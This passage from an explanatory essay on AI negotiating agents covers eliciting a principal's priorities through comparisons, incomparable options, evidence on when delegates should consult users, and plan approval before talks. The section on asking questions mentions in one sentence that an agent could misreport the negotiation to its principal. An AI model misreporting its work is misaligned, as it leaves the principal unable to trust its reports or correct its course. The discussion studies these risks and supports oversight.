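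The same paper proves a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed, even with perfect answers. The number grows in proportion to the number of issues, but halving the acceptable error adds only a fixed number of comparisons per issue. As a rough illustration, suppose a contract has five issues and the agent measures four of them against the fifth. If each answer halves the uncertainty about one of those four, narrowing each to about a sixteenth of its original range takes four comparisons per issue, or sixteen in total.

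Sixteen questions are too many for someone buying a bicycle, but they are worth answering for a firm that will use the answers in 2,000 supplier negotiations, as long as the suppliers are similar enough for the same priorities to apply.

Principals can't rank some options. A buyer, for example, may have no rate at which they would trade a lower price against a supplier's record on workplace safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare produces misleading data and can make a rational person look inconsistent. The agent should therefore accept "I can't compare these" as an answer and bring any such choice back to the principal. If the principal instead considers the options nearly equal, the agent can safely pick either one.

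### When to ask

Human negotiators keep learning about their own side during talks. Druckman's *Boundary role conflict* describes them as watching the other side for signs of movement and their own side for evidence of its preferences. AI delegates can do the same by asking questions as offers come in.

Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence on when to give guidance. When a simulated user gave guidance only before the talks, delegates earned 7.0% more than delegates without a user, about half of the 13.7% gain from consulting the user throughout. In the comparison of four models, guidance before the talks accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain, so the value of later questions depends on the model.

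Written preferences may still be useful despite these results. The delegates that couldn't talk to a user had the user's full preferences in their prompts, while the others had to ask for them. The largest gains from asking came in haggling over one price (35.8%) and in dividing $100 (25.9%). Asking brought no significant gain in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where success depended on finding trades. Talking with a user seems to have helped agents claim a larger share, but not find trades that a written statement would have missed.

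Asking the principal questions throughout the talks has drawbacks too. Each question gives the agent another chance to misreport the negotiation. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* also notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. Anthropic's coding tool now has a mode in which the agent shows its whole plan, so the user can edit and approve it before any work begins.

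A negotiating agent could do the same by writing down what it thinks the principal's priorities are and the first two packages it intends to offer. The buyer in the delivery example would probably notice if the agent planned to start by giving up fast delivery to protect the price, even if the buyer had never thought to say which mattered more. No one has yet tested this on AI negotiators.

During the talks, the agent needs to ask the buyer a question only when the answer could change what it does next. Work on mediated negotiation supports stopping the questions early, because a mediator aims for a deal close to the best available for both sides and doesn't need to learn all their preferences. If the supplier offers fast delivery at a high price and the agent isn't sure that this beats no deal, it can ask the buyer. The buyer then compares an actual offer with the alternative, which is much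 easier than guessing months earlier how many points each was worth.
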